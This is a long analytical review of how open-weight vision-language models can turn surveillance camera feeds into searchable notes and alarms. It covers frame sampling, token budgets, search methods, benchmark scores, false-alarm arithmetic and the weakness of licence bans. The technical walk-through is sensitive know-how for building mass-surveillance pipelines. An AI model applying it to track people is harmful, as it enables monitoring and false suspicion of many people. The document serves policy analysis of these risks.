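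Training a model to refuse surveillance requests cannot replace leaving the skill out, because the model still has the skill and its refusals do not reliably last once users have the weights.

### Licences that forbid surveillance

Some developers instead use their licences to limit how models are used. SoftwareSeni's *Llama Mistral DeepSeek and Qwen Licence Terms Compared for Commercial Use* reports that Meta's Llama licence restricts certain surveillance uses, and tianpan.co (2026) describes a growing number of community licences that prohibit surveillance or military use.

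Most popular models carry no such limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive licence that lets people use the model for almost anything. According to the site Pengupress, Google has since released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, without the use policy of earlier versions.

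Where a ban does exist, the developer would struggle to enforce it. To enforce it as a contract, the developer has to show that the user agreed to it, and American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Copyright may not cover the weights at all, because they are the product of a training process and copyright requires a human author. Some developers, including Alibaba, publish a use policy alongside a permissive licence, and Chae and colleagues argue that the licence's broad grant of rights often overrides the policy.

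A developer has to find out about a breach before it can take anyone to court. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) calls the tools for detecting breaches "severely lacking". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* asks people to report violations by email, which is unlikely to uncover a model running on a police force's own servers.

A ban in a model's licence may still have some effect on companies. A vendor that sells camera software to cities has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) tells businesses to check the licence first. But many models have permissive licences, so the vendor can choose one of those instead.

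Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, accept that weak licences leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse. They would still rather have legislators than private companies decide which uses of AI to restrict. A statute against mass surveillance would apply to an agency whichever model it had downloaded.

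## How does a model turn a camera feed into notes?

Most of a camera note-taking system is ordinary software. A program picks still images from the feed, sends them to a vision-language model with an instruction, and stores the model's answer with the time and the camera's location. Users then search the stored text. Every step loses some of what the camera recorded, and later steps can't recover it unless the owner has kept the footage.

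### Choosing the frames

A camera that records 25 images, or frames, a second produces more than two million a day. Most are nearly identical to the one before, so the system sends the model only a sample, for example one frame every ten seconds. This is called frame sampling.

Sampling misses short events. If something stays in view for *d* seconds and the system takes a frame every *T* seconds, the chance that a frame shows it is *d*/*T* when *d* is shorter than *T*. With a frame every ten seconds, a cyclist who crosses the picture in six seconds has a 60% chance of appearing in the record, and a two-second handover of a package has a 20% chance. A frame every two seconds would catch both, but the model would have to process five times as many images.

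A simple filter can remove much of that work. The program compares each sampled frame with the last one it kept and drops the new one if few pixels have changed. This needs no AI model, and in an empty car park it may remove nearly every frame. But a person at the far end of the car park changes many fewer pixels than swaying branches or passing headlights, so a filter strict enough to ignore those will also drop some of the people the owner wanted to record. The system should also log that the camera was working, because otherwise an hour without notes could mean a quiet street or a broken camera.

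### From pixels to tokens

Software converts each frame into tokens because the model can't read pixels directly. Most of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models first divide the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The model then averages each three-by-three block of patches into one token, as Google's *Vision understanding* explains, so each token covers a square 48 pixels wide. The user chooses a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, and the software resizes the image to fit.

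Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists how many pixels each budget allows. A full-HD camera frame has about 2.1 million, so the smaller budgets shrink it considerably. For a person 100 pixels tall and a number plate 60 pixels wide in the original frame, the effect is as follows:

| Tokens per frame | Pixels allowed | Height of the person | Width of the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 161,000 | 28 pixels | 17 pixels |
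| 280 | 645,000 | 56 pixels | 33 pixels |
| 1,120 | 2.6 million | 100 pixels | 60 pixels |

At 280 tokens, each character on a seven-character plate is less than five pixels wide, which is too small to read reliably. At 70 tokens, the whole person is shorter than the square that one token covers. The model may still report that someone is there, but the image contains little detail about the person's clothing or what they are carrying.

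Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, recommends low token budgets for captions and video, and high ones for reading small text. Surveillance footage often involves both kinds of task. Patel's cost estimate allows 1,000 tokens per image, which is close to Gemma's highest setting, so it already covers nearly full detail.

### Single frames or clips

The simplest system sends the model one frame at a time. The model can describe what is in each frame, but it has no information about what came before or after. For example, a person standing at an open car door looks much the same whether they are getting in or out.

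A model can also take a clip, which is a sequence of frames. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, receives a text label such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Molmo2 uses similar labels. The labels let the model compare frames and work out that the door opened before the person got out.

Each frame of a clip gets less detail than a single photograph. Molmo2 can process up to 24 enlarged sections of a photograph as well as the whole picture. In a video, it gets one reduced version of each frame, and Clark and colleagues merge nine patches into each token instead of four to keep the number of tokens manageable.

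Open models differ a lot in how much video they take at once:

| Model | Frames per second | Maximum frames | Longest clip at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 1 | 60 | 1 minute |
| Molmo2 | 2 | 384 | 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 2,048 | 17 minutes |

Molmo2 can accept a longer video, but it spreads its 384 frames evenly across it. For an hour of footage, that is one frame every nine seconds, so it misses short events just as a system that samples single frames does. Qwen3-VL loses detail instead. Alibaba's tests allowed up to 640 or 768 tokens per frame but only 224,000 for the whole video, which leaves an average of 109 tokens per frame when the model uses all 2,048 frames. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, used Qwen3-VL with a similar trade-off between the number of frames and their resolution.

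Newer models accept longer inputs. Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 27B takes images and video and can handle 262,000 tokens at once, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released the weights of one of its smaller Qwen4 models, which can handle more than a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). At 280 tokens per frame, a million tokens would hold about an hour of video at one frame a second, but this doesn't show whether the model can find a two-second event in that hour.

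Closed models don't necessarily get more frames than open ones. *VideoNet* (2026), a test of how well models recognise actions, mostly used the sampling methods that developers recommend. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 one frame a second, capped at 256 frames for GPT-5.4, and gave Qwen3-VL two frames a second.

Despite these limits, the program can process a continuous feed by cutting it into short clips. The model may misinterpret an event that falls across a cut, so the clips should overlap. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), which captions video to train AI agents, uses overlapping clips at four time scales. At three of these scales, an eight-second clip starts every four seconds, a 24-second clip every 12, and a 64-second clip every 32. The eight-second clips have four frames a second and can capture quick movements, while the 64-second clips have one frame every two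 seconds and show how the parts of a longer activity relate.

### Writing the notes

The model also needs an instruction on what to write down. *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) includes one for making searchable notes on video clips. Under this instruction, the model must write short sentences with one small action in each, and include colours, positions and any readable text. It must not guess at names, emotions or intentions. If nothing moves, it writes a single sentence about the scene.

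A 20-word note leaves out nearly everything in the picture. If the model's instructions don't mention shoes, a later search for a man in yellow shoes will probably find nothing, even if the camera recorded the shoes clearly. The model can also describe things that aren't there, and these errors stay in the record for every later search.

The program stores each note with its start and end times. Researchers call this "dense video captioning". The survey *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026) defines it as a set of event captions, each with its own time interval. The resulting log takes up far less space than the video, and ordinary database software can sort it by time or camera.

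### Searching the notes

A keyword search for "white van" finds every note that contains those words, but misses one that says "pale delivery vehicle". To find that note, the system can use an embedding model, which turns text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system usually compares the query's vector *q* with a note's vector *n* by cosine similarity, *q*·*n* / (|*q*||*n*|), which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. It ranks the notes by this number and shows the user the best matches. It will return the closest notes even if the van was never there, so someone has to check them.

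*SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to find similar surveillance clips. A vision-language model describes each clip, and an embedding model turns each sentence of the description into a vector. Two clips are as similar as their best-matching pair of sentences, so one relevant sentence in a long description is enough to match two clips.

A system can also skip the notes and search the images themselves. OpenAI released the weights of CLIP, an early model for this, in 2021. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from Google, which has only 744 million parameters and turns text, images and video into the same kind of vector, 768 numbers long. A typed query can then match a clip that nobody has described. But a person can't read the 768 numbers to find out why a clip came up.

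Similarity search has trouble distinguishing opposite actions. "A man loads a van" and "a man unloads a van" are nearly the same sentence, and single frames of the two events may be identical. Rabasseda and colleagues built their benchmark from seven such pairs, including opening and closing a car door, and found that current models still do poorly on them.

### Ten minutes in a car park

Suppose a camera films a car park from 14:00 to 14:10. It records 15,000 frames, and the system samples one every ten seconds, which leaves 60. The filter drops 55 because almost nothing has changed, and the model describes the other five:

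| Time | Note |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | A silver hatchback is parked by the entrance. No people visible. |
| 14:03:10 | A white van is parked beside the silver hatchback. No people visible. |
| 14:03:30 | The van's rear doors are open. A person in a red jacket stands behind it, holding a cardboard box. |
| 14:03:40 | The van's rear doors are closed. No people visible. |
| 14:07:50 | The silver hatchback is parked by the entrance. The van is gone. |

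An investigator can tell from the notes that a white van arrived in the car park between 14:03:00 and 14:03:10 and left between 14:07:40 and 14:07:50, assuming the filter correctly dropped the frames in between.

The investigator can't tell from the notes whether the person was loading the box or unloading it, because the important movement happened between two samples. A model that received those ten seconds as a clip, at two frames a second, would have about 20 frames and might get it right.

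If the owner has kept the video, though, the investigator can watch it from 14:03:20. The notes have narrowed ten minutes of footage to less than one, which is most of the work of a search. A model can therefore be useful for searching even if its notes are too crude to answer the final question, but the notes have to be much better if no video was kept.

### What language models add to older systems

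Software was analysing surveillance video long before vision-language models existed. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that most commercial cameras now have some form of video analytics built in. Older systems could search for, say, a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case and send an alarm when something met a set condition.

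But developers had to train those systems on each kind of object, and they often performed poorly on anything else. A vision-language model also draws on what it has learned from text. In Stanley's example, a model can find a zebra without having been trained on a picture of one, because it has learned that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. A camera operator can therefore run a new kind of search without a new training project.

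Vision-language models are also easier to use. The operator can type a request in everyday language instead of choosing from a menu. Stanley warns that requests could include "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". A menu without that option would make such a search at least slightly harder.

Stanley doesn't treat the new systems as reliable. When the trade publication IPVM tested one security company's product, it got some very good results and some very bad ones, and models in general have trouble counting and telling where things are in relation to one another. People may still act on the results without checking them.

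### Six jobs that people call surveillance

Patel's phrase about taking notes on a camera feed covers only part of what people usually mean by AI surveillance. It helps to separate six jobs, since they need different tools:

| Job | What the user gets | What does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | A written record of the scene | Vision-language model |
| Searching | Footage that matches a request | Vision-language or embedding model |
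| Raising alarms | A warning while something is happening | Vision-language model or older detector |
| Identifying people | A name | Face recognition |
| Following someone across cameras | A route | Software that matches faces, bodies or vehicles |
| Joining footage to other records | An address, a purchase, a phone call | Database software |

A vision-language model can write the descriptions itself, and these notes make the footage searchable. It can also raise alarms if the program prompts it about each clip on arrival. Alarms are more demanding than search because the system has to process every clip within seconds, while notes for search can wait until night, when computers are idle. Someone also has to respond to each false alarm.

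Identifying people usually requires face recognition, which Stanley classes as a form of video analytics. The software finds a face, turns it into a vector and compares it with the vectors of known faces. A vision-language model has no collection of known faces to search. It may name a celebrity whose captioned photographs were in its training data, but it will describe almost everyone else in general terms, such as "a person in a red jacket". Free face recognition software, such as Carnegie Mellon University's OpenFace, has been available since the mid-2010s. A large collection of named faces is much harder to get, although a government may already have one from passports or driving licences.

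Number-plate reading is also an older technology, and the open-source OpenALPR has been available to programmers for about as long. A vision-language model can read a plate too, if the image is sharp enough and the token budget is high. Dedicated plate cameras avoid much of this difficulty by filming a small area close up, often in infrared. Neither face recognition nor plate reading depends on a model from a frontier company, so both remain available if one of those companies refuses.

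Some vision-language models can follow a person within a single video. On a test by Clark and colleagues, which penalises both missed and misplaced positions, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 scored 82 out of 100 for animals but only 48 for people. The closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 62 for animals and 31 for people. Following someone from one camera to the next is harder, because the person leaves the picture and reappears at another angle, perhaps minutes later and among others in similar clothes. An agency can use notes to narrow the search to people in red jackets on nearby streets. To identify the same person among them, it would normally use software built to match people's appearance, or follow the person's car by its number plate.

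To join footage to other records, the system needs something that appears in both. A plate number can lead to the vehicle's registered owner, and a name can lead to bank or phone records. A model can read the plate number from the image, and a language model can help write the database query, but the agency still needs access to the records. The full surveillance that Patel expects by 2027 or 2028 depends heavily on that access.

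## How well do open models describe and search surveillance footage?

Small open models can already write rough notes on surveillance footage. On real camera clips, they mention about three of five basic facts about the scene, roughly as many as the closed models tested on the same clips. They are much less reliable on details, such as whether someone opened or closed a car boot.

### Describing clips

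The most direct test is in *Thinking with Cameras* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells software for analysing camera images. They collected 14,133 surveillance videos, averaging about a minute, and set aside 1,000 for testing. Each model described the test videos, and a description earned 20 points for each of five elements it got right: the place, the time of day, the people or other subjects, what they were doing, and the objects involved. GPT-5.5 graded the descriptions against the correct labels, and the researchers checked its grading by hand.

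The 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 61.8 out of 100. LLaVA-OneVision-2, another open model of that size, scored 66.6, the highest of any model the researchers used as released.

The grader checked only whether each correct element appeared in the description, so a model would lose no points for adding a dog that wasn't there.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL further on the other 13,133 videos, using eight data-centre processors. Its description score rose from 61.8 to 76.3, well above every closed model in the comparison. An agency with its own footage could do the same, because it can retrain an open-weight model.

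The gain was smaller on unfamiliar cameras, though. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 1,190 questions from *UDVideoQA* (2026), a set of 28,800 questions and answers about traffic-camera footage. When each model was shown only the central ninth of the picture, the retrained model scored 47.4%, the original Qwen3-VL 41.3%, and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 54.9%. The retrained model overtook Gemini only when it could move and zoom its view within the full picture, which raised its score to 57.0%.

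### Answering questions about footage

In a larger comparison of more recent open models, *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on the same 500 questions about videos from UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance footage. The models chose from fixed answers based on the collection's labels and did not write descriptions. The paper doesn't give the wording of the questions or the score expected from random guessing, so the results are more useful for ranking models than for judging how often their descriptions would be right.

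Of the 33 models, 21 are ordinary vision-language models, and these are some of their scores:

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 38.8 |

Above a certain size, extra parameters made little difference. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored within about four points of a version almost nine times as large.

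Qwen3.8-27B's low score is surprising, since it is newer than the Qwen3.5 models and nearly matches much larger models on text. It seems to take in enough of the video but do badly when it has to answer at once. Developers trained the other 12 models in the comparison specifically to pick an answer in a single step, and the three that are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B scored between 71.8% and 77.0% on the same questions.

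Reasoning improved scores somewhat. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning per question, Qwen3.8-27B's average over 32 video tasks rose from 62.5% to 67.0%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's rose from 66.0% to 68.7%. Lin and colleagues don't give a separate surveillance score for these runs, so it isn't clear how much reasoning helps with surveillance footage. Reasoning also takes more compute. Qwen3.8-27B used about 1,100 tokens of reasoning per question, slightly more than Patel allows for a whole camera image.

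Reasoning also made the models' stated confidence less reliable. Lin and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probability a model gives each possible answer and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). A score of 0 is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible. Qwen3.8-27B's score worsened from 0.509 to 0.604 even though more of its answers were right. A system that asks a person to check only the uncertain notes would therefore miss more of the bad ones.

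An older test, *SurveillanceVQA-589K* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, May 2025), shows which kinds of question are hard. The researchers cut 159 hours of surveillance video into 31,548 short clips and generated 589,380 questions and answers about them. Eight open models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote free-form answers, which a language model graded from 0 to 5.

The best model, LLaVA-Video-7B, averaged 3.02. It had an advantage because the researchers had used the same model to help write the descriptions behind the questions. It scored highest on questions about where things were (3.47) and lowest on questions about what had caused an incident (1.52), where no model reached 2. This weakness matters less for note-taking, since a useful note can record that a man fell without explaining why.

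### Searching for similar events

Rabasseda and colleagues tested search with the method described earlier, in which a model describes each clip and the system compares the descriptions. Each search starts from a clip rather than a typed request, and ranks the other clips by similarity to it.

They measured the rankings by mean average precision. If a search has *R* correct clips, its average precision is

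AP = (1/*R*) Σ *P*(*k*),

where the sum runs over the positions *k* at which a correct clip appears and *P*(*k*) is the share of correct clips among the first *k* results. If the two correct clips come first and fourth, for example, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%. The mean over all searches is the final score.

The easier task was to find clips of the same kind of activity, such as someone opening or closing a boot, among 9,882 clips. A random ranking would score 3.4%. The open MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 38.3%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 33.2%. Even at 38.3%, a user would have to reject many wrong results. CLIP4Clip, an older type of model that compares videos directly instead of writing notes about them, scored 36.6%. Written notes therefore offered little advantage in accuracy for this kind of search, although a person can read them.

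Scores depended on the instruction. When Rabasseda and colleagues asked the models to classify the actions instead of giving a general description, MiniCPM-V 4.5 improved from 34.4% to 38.3%, and the largest Qwen3-VL model nearly doubled its score, from 14.7% to 29.1%. This dependence is a problem for a general log, because whoever writes the instruction has to guess what people will later search for.

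The harder task was to tell opposite actions apart, such as loading and unloading a vehicle. A random ranking scores 50.3%, and no model did much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 53.9%, and MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 53.6%. Sending MiniCPM-V 4.5 seven frames a second instead of one did not help.

These results make it less likely that more frames would have settled the car-park example, at least for the models that Rabasseda and colleagues tested. The test clips even had advantages over a raw feed, because each showed a single action and the researchers had cropped it around the people and vehicles involved.

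### Open against closed models

People and vehicles often take up a small part of a surveillance image. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on objects of at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. A person 100 pixels tall in a full-HD frame shrinks to roughly this size when the system encodes the frame in 280 tokens.

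The test has 18,204 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.2 answered 58.97% correctly and the open InternVL3.5-14B 58.65%, a difference of about 58 questions. The open model nearly matched GPT-5.2 on this test even though it came out four months earlier, in August 2025. However, the photos come from cars, aircraft, drones, satellites and underwater cameras, not fixed surveillance cameras.

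People scored 82.5%, but this figure is rough. The human scores for driving scenes are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that people answered only about 21 questions of each type.

The table compares the best open and closed models on each test, leaving out the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own footage:

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Describing surveillance clips (out of 100) | LLaVA-OneVision-2: 66.6 | Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite: 65.4 |
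| Naming the type of event, from ten (%) | Video-o3: 53.2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 59.3 |
| Finding similar vehicle activity (%) | MiniCPM-V 4.5: 38.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 33.2 |
| Telling opposite vehicle actions apart (%) | MiniCPM-V 4.5: 53.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 53.9 |
| Questions about small objects (%) | InternVL3.5-14B: 58.7 | GPT-5.2: 59.0 |

Closed models are clearly ahead only at naming the type of event. That task is closer to raising alarms than to taking notes.

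However, most of the closed models in the table are cheaper versions built for speed, and none is the strongest model its company sells. Han and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. A top closed model with reasoning switched on might do considerably better. Most of the open models were also small, with no more than 14 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show the best that open models can do either.

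Results on general video tests are mixed. Molmo2 beat two closed models from 2025. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reported in November that its open model, which has 35 billion parameters, beats some small closed models at understanding video with sound and is "approaching" Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was by then almost a year old, a longer lag than most estimates for open models in general. Much surveillance footage has no sound, so the result may not apply to it.

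None of these tests compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 or Kimi K3 with the current top models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on surveillance video. The evidence supports the narrower claim that small open models describe such footage about as well as inexpensive closed ones. This comparison is still useful for judging Patel's argument, because operators are unlikely to pay to run the most expensive model on every camera.

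### What the models get wrong

Rabasseda and colleagues read MiniCPM-V 4.5's notes on 97 clips of people opening or closing a car boot. They sorted each note by its most serious fault:

| Result | Notes |
|---|---|
| Invented or incoherent content | 34 |
| Right action, wrong direction or order | 16 |
| Important movement left out | 12 |
| Intermediate step left out, otherwise right | 9 |
| Fully correct | 26 |

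Counting the notes that merely skipped a step, 35 of the 97 were usable as a record of what happened.

*Invented details.* One note wrongly described a person on the roof of a car. Another repeated a sentence about two people taking things out of the boot, with small variations. In a search, an invented detail adds a false result, which someone can reject in a few seconds by watching the clip. The error becomes serious if the owner has deleted the video, or if another program acts on the note without anyone checking it.

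*Missing details.* Omissions do more damage to a searchable log, since nobody will check a clip that the search doesn't return. Repeated notes help if the subject stays in view. Suppose a model mentions a van in 60% of the notes that should include it, and the van stays in view for three notes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three notes omit it is 0.4³, or about 6%. Often the errors won't be independent, because a van half hidden behind a tree in one frame will usually be half hidden in the next.

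*Time and direction.* If a model confuses loading a car with unloading it, an investigator can still find people near the back of the car, because either description leads to the right clip. But the investigator can't tell from the log which of the two happened. Even after training on surveillance footage, Zhang and colleagues' model sometimes described running as walking and overlooked falls. Missing a fall would matter a lot in a hospital or a care home.

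Newer models may be better at recognizing the direction of motion. Lin and colleagues tested this with short videos of people handling objects. Qwen3.8-27B got 86.6% right, and a version that other developers had trained to choose answers got 96.6%. Gemma 4 26B-A4B got 66.0%, and the weakest model got 49.2%. The action in these videos is much closer to the camera than in most surveillance footage, but the results suggest that open models won't always score near random on opposite actions.

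*Counting.* InternVL3.5-14B picked the right total for small objects in 72% of driving scenes and 42% of aerial images, while people scored 76% and 68%. Models did worse at counting repeated actions. When Lin and colleagues asked how often an action occurred in a video, no model chose the right range more than 28.6% of the time, and reasoning raised the best score only to 30.2%. A search for "a group of people by the gate" can still work if the model miscounts, but an estimate of how many people attended a protest will be wrong, and a search for exactly three men will miss some groups of three.

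*Small or dark images.* Judging by the small-object scores, models will often miss a distant person's clothing or belongings or describe them wrongly. Night footage is harder to assess because none of the scores above separates day from night. Many cameras switch to infrared at night and record in black and white, so a search for a red jacket will fail with any model, although the model can still record that someone was there.

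### How accurate do the notes need to be?

How well open models search surveillance footage depends on what happens after a search. Suppose a police force wants to find a white van that passed one of 40 cameras on a certain day. The system filters out frames in which nothing changed and writes 500 notes per camera, or 20,000 in total. Ten of those notes were written from frames that show the van.

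If the model mentions the van in 60% of those notes, roughly the rate at which the models in Zhang and colleagues' test captured each element, the search finds six of the ten. If it also wrongly mentions a white van in 0.5% of the other notes, the search returns about 100 false results. An officer can watch ten seconds of video for each of the 106 results in about 18 minutes, instead of searching through 960 hours of footage.

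Fewer than 6% of the search results in this example are correct, but the log still saves a lot of work. It would be worthless as evidence in court, and sending officers after every white van it mentions would be reckless. The police also could not use it to prove that the van was absent, because a vehicle that is in view for only one note has a 40% chance of not being mentioned.

A very large system could save storage space by keeping only the notes, but then nobody could check a result against the footage. The agency would have a record of millions of people's movements and no way to tell the true entries from the invented ones. An agency that cares little about mistakes may do this anyway, which would harm the people it wrongly suspects.

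Single errors matter less to someone studying patterns over weeks. If a model records a delivery van outside a shop on most of the mornings it comes, the log will still show the routine. Repeated errors are more dangerous, because a model that mistakes the same shadow for a person every evening will put a false routine in the log.

None of these studies ran a model on a live feed for weeks and then measured how well people could search the resulting log. The closest is another test by Lin and colleagues, in which a model must detect and locate a short clip inserted into a long video. OneJev-27B, one of the modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, got 94.2% right when it looked at one frame a second. When it was limited to 16 to 64 frames for the whole video, its score fell to between 60.2% and 84.6%. A model can therefore handle a long recording if the system samples it often enough, though an inserted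 clip probably stands out more than a real event would.

The surveillance tests also contain far more action than a normal feed. Every clip in Zhang and colleagues' collection shows one of ten types of incident, whereas most real notes would describe an empty pavement or a row of parked cars. The number of false results a search returns depends largely on how often the model invents something in those dull scenes. The 0.5% in the example is an assumption, and none of these tests measures the real rate.

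## Can open models tell when something on camera needs attention?

The open models that researchers have tested can narrow footage down to the parts most worth watching, but they are too unreliable to run live alarms on many cameras. When they judge one frame at a time, they either miss most of what matters or flag far more than anyone could check. Light retraining helps a lot, at least on footage like the training videos.

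### Why alarms are harder than notes

Someone searching old footage already has a reason to look, but an alarm system has to monitor every camera continuously and detect what is worth interrupting someone for, with no prior sign that anything has happened.

Nearly all of those decisions concern scenes in which nothing is wrong, so even a low false-positive rate (the share of uneventful frames that the system flags) can produce more false alarms than real ones. The system also needs good recall, which means flagging a large share of the real events. A system can easily do well on one of these measures alone by flagging almost nothing or almost everything.

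What counts as an event also depends on the place. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of running, which is normal in a park but may be suspicious in a restricted area. An alarm system has to distinguish these cases itself, whereas a note can just record that someone ran, and whoever reads it later can judge whether it matters.

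Mistakes also do more harm, because a false alarm can send police officers to someone who has done nothing wrong. If most alarms are false, staff are likely to stop taking them seriously.

### One question per frame

Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, tested four open models as a first filter for police footage. The researchers work at the University of Padua and the Italian security firm CY4GATE. The models have about 7 billion parameters each and date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are well behind today's best small models.

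The footage was about 34 hours long and consisted of 950 videos of 13 kinds of crime and accident from the UCF-Crime collection. The system took one frame a second and paired it with a yes-or-no question about the kind of incident the video was known to contain. For a video of a fight, the simplest wording was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" Two other wordings were less direct. Any answer other than a clear yes counted as no alarm.

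To check the answers, the researchers marked by hand every sampled frame from 65 of the videos. The activity in question was visible in 2,342 of the 5,909 frames. They also ran the models on 50 ordinary videos and asked about all 13 kinds of incident in each.

| Model | Relevant frames flagged (%) | Other frames in crime videos flagged (%) | Frames in ordinary videos flagged (%) | Crime videos with at least one flag (%) |
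|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4 | 6.4 | 0.07 | 66.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.7 | 17.8 | 1.4 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3 | 55.0 | 17.1 | 95.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7 | 82.0 | 41.9 | 99.1 |

InstructBLIP flagged almost all the relevant frames because it answered yes almost every time. The four models differ mostly in how readily they say yes. None of them flagged relevant frames at a rate more than 24 percentage points above its rate for other frames in the same videos. Qwen2.5-VL is still the most useful of the four for rare events, because it flagged relevant frames at four times the rate of other frames.

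The wording of the question mattered as well. Under one of the indirect wordings, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames.

Qwen2.5-VL flagged nothing in a third of the crime videos, even though its recall was 25% per frame and the hand-checked videos had an average of 36 relevant frames each. If it had an independent 25% chance of flagging each relevant frame, ten frames would give it about a 95% chance of flagging at least one. It seems to recognise some events repeatedly and miss others entirely, so a higher sampling rate would not help much. It flagged at least one frame in 87% of the videos of fights and robberies, but in only 23% of the videos of shootings.

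Cavasin and colleagues propose the system for triage, in which an officer looks at the flagged frames and decides what they mean. The models processed the footage in less time than it would take to watch, so the system could save police a lot of time on seized recordings. Police would have to accept missing some crimes in the unflagged footage, which nobody would watch.

### How many false alarms a day?

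A system that checks one frame every ten seconds checks 8,640 frames a day. At Qwen2.5-VL's false-positive rate of 6.4%, one camera would produce about 556 false flags a day for each question asked about each frame. At the 0.07% rate measured on ordinary videos, it would produce about six.

The two rates differ because they come from different kinds of frames. The 6.4% comes from crime videos, at moments when the crime itself was not visible. These frames might show two men squaring up before a fight, or a shop just after a robbery, and the model was asked about the crime that the scene resembled. The ordinary videos contained no crimes, and most of the 13 questions were about events that a given scene did not resemble, such as a fire in an ordinary car park.

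An ordinary camera should be closer to the lower rate most of the time, and a camera outside a nightclub at closing time may be closer to the higher one. The lower rate is rough because Qwen2.5-VL's false flags came from only about 30 of the 1,950 combinations of video, incident and wording, so adding or removing one confusing scene would change it noticeably. Six false flags a day is also the rate for a single question, and a system that asked about all 13 kinds of incident would produce about 79 a day, some on the same frame.

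How many of the flags are right depends on how common the event is. If a share π of all frames shows the event, *r* is the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

On the hand-checked frames, 40% of which showed the activity, Qwen2.5-VL's precision was about 72%. If a fight takes place in front of a camera for 100 seconds, ten of the day's 8,640 frames show it. At a recall of 25%, the system flags two or three of those ten. If there are also 556 false flags, fewer than one flag in 200 is correct, compared with about three in ten if there are six false flags.

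But few cameras record a fight every day. If a camera records one a year, even the lower rate gives about 2,200 false flags for two or three correct ones.

For a city with 1,000 cameras, checking each false flag for 30 seconds would take about 50 hours of staff time a day at the lower rate and more than 4,600 at the higher one, again for a single question. Software can reduce these totals by merging flags from neighbouring frames into one alarm and skipping frames in which nothing has changed. This would help most on quiet cameras, but busy cameras are the most likely to show a fight.

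### Getting more out of the same model

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it responds, but a yes or no omits that probability. The output is yes whether the probability of yes is 56% or 94%, although the 94% case deserves attention first. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, used the probability of yes as an alarm score, which lets the user choose how high it must be to trigger an alarm.

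They compared the two methods with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The models judged each short segment of the UCF-Crime test videos from eight frames spread over a longer stretch of video. With false alarms limited to 1% of normal frames, the plain answers caught 1% of incident frames on average, and the probabilities caught 16%. The plain answers do so badly because when a model says yes too often, the user can't keep only its most confident answers.

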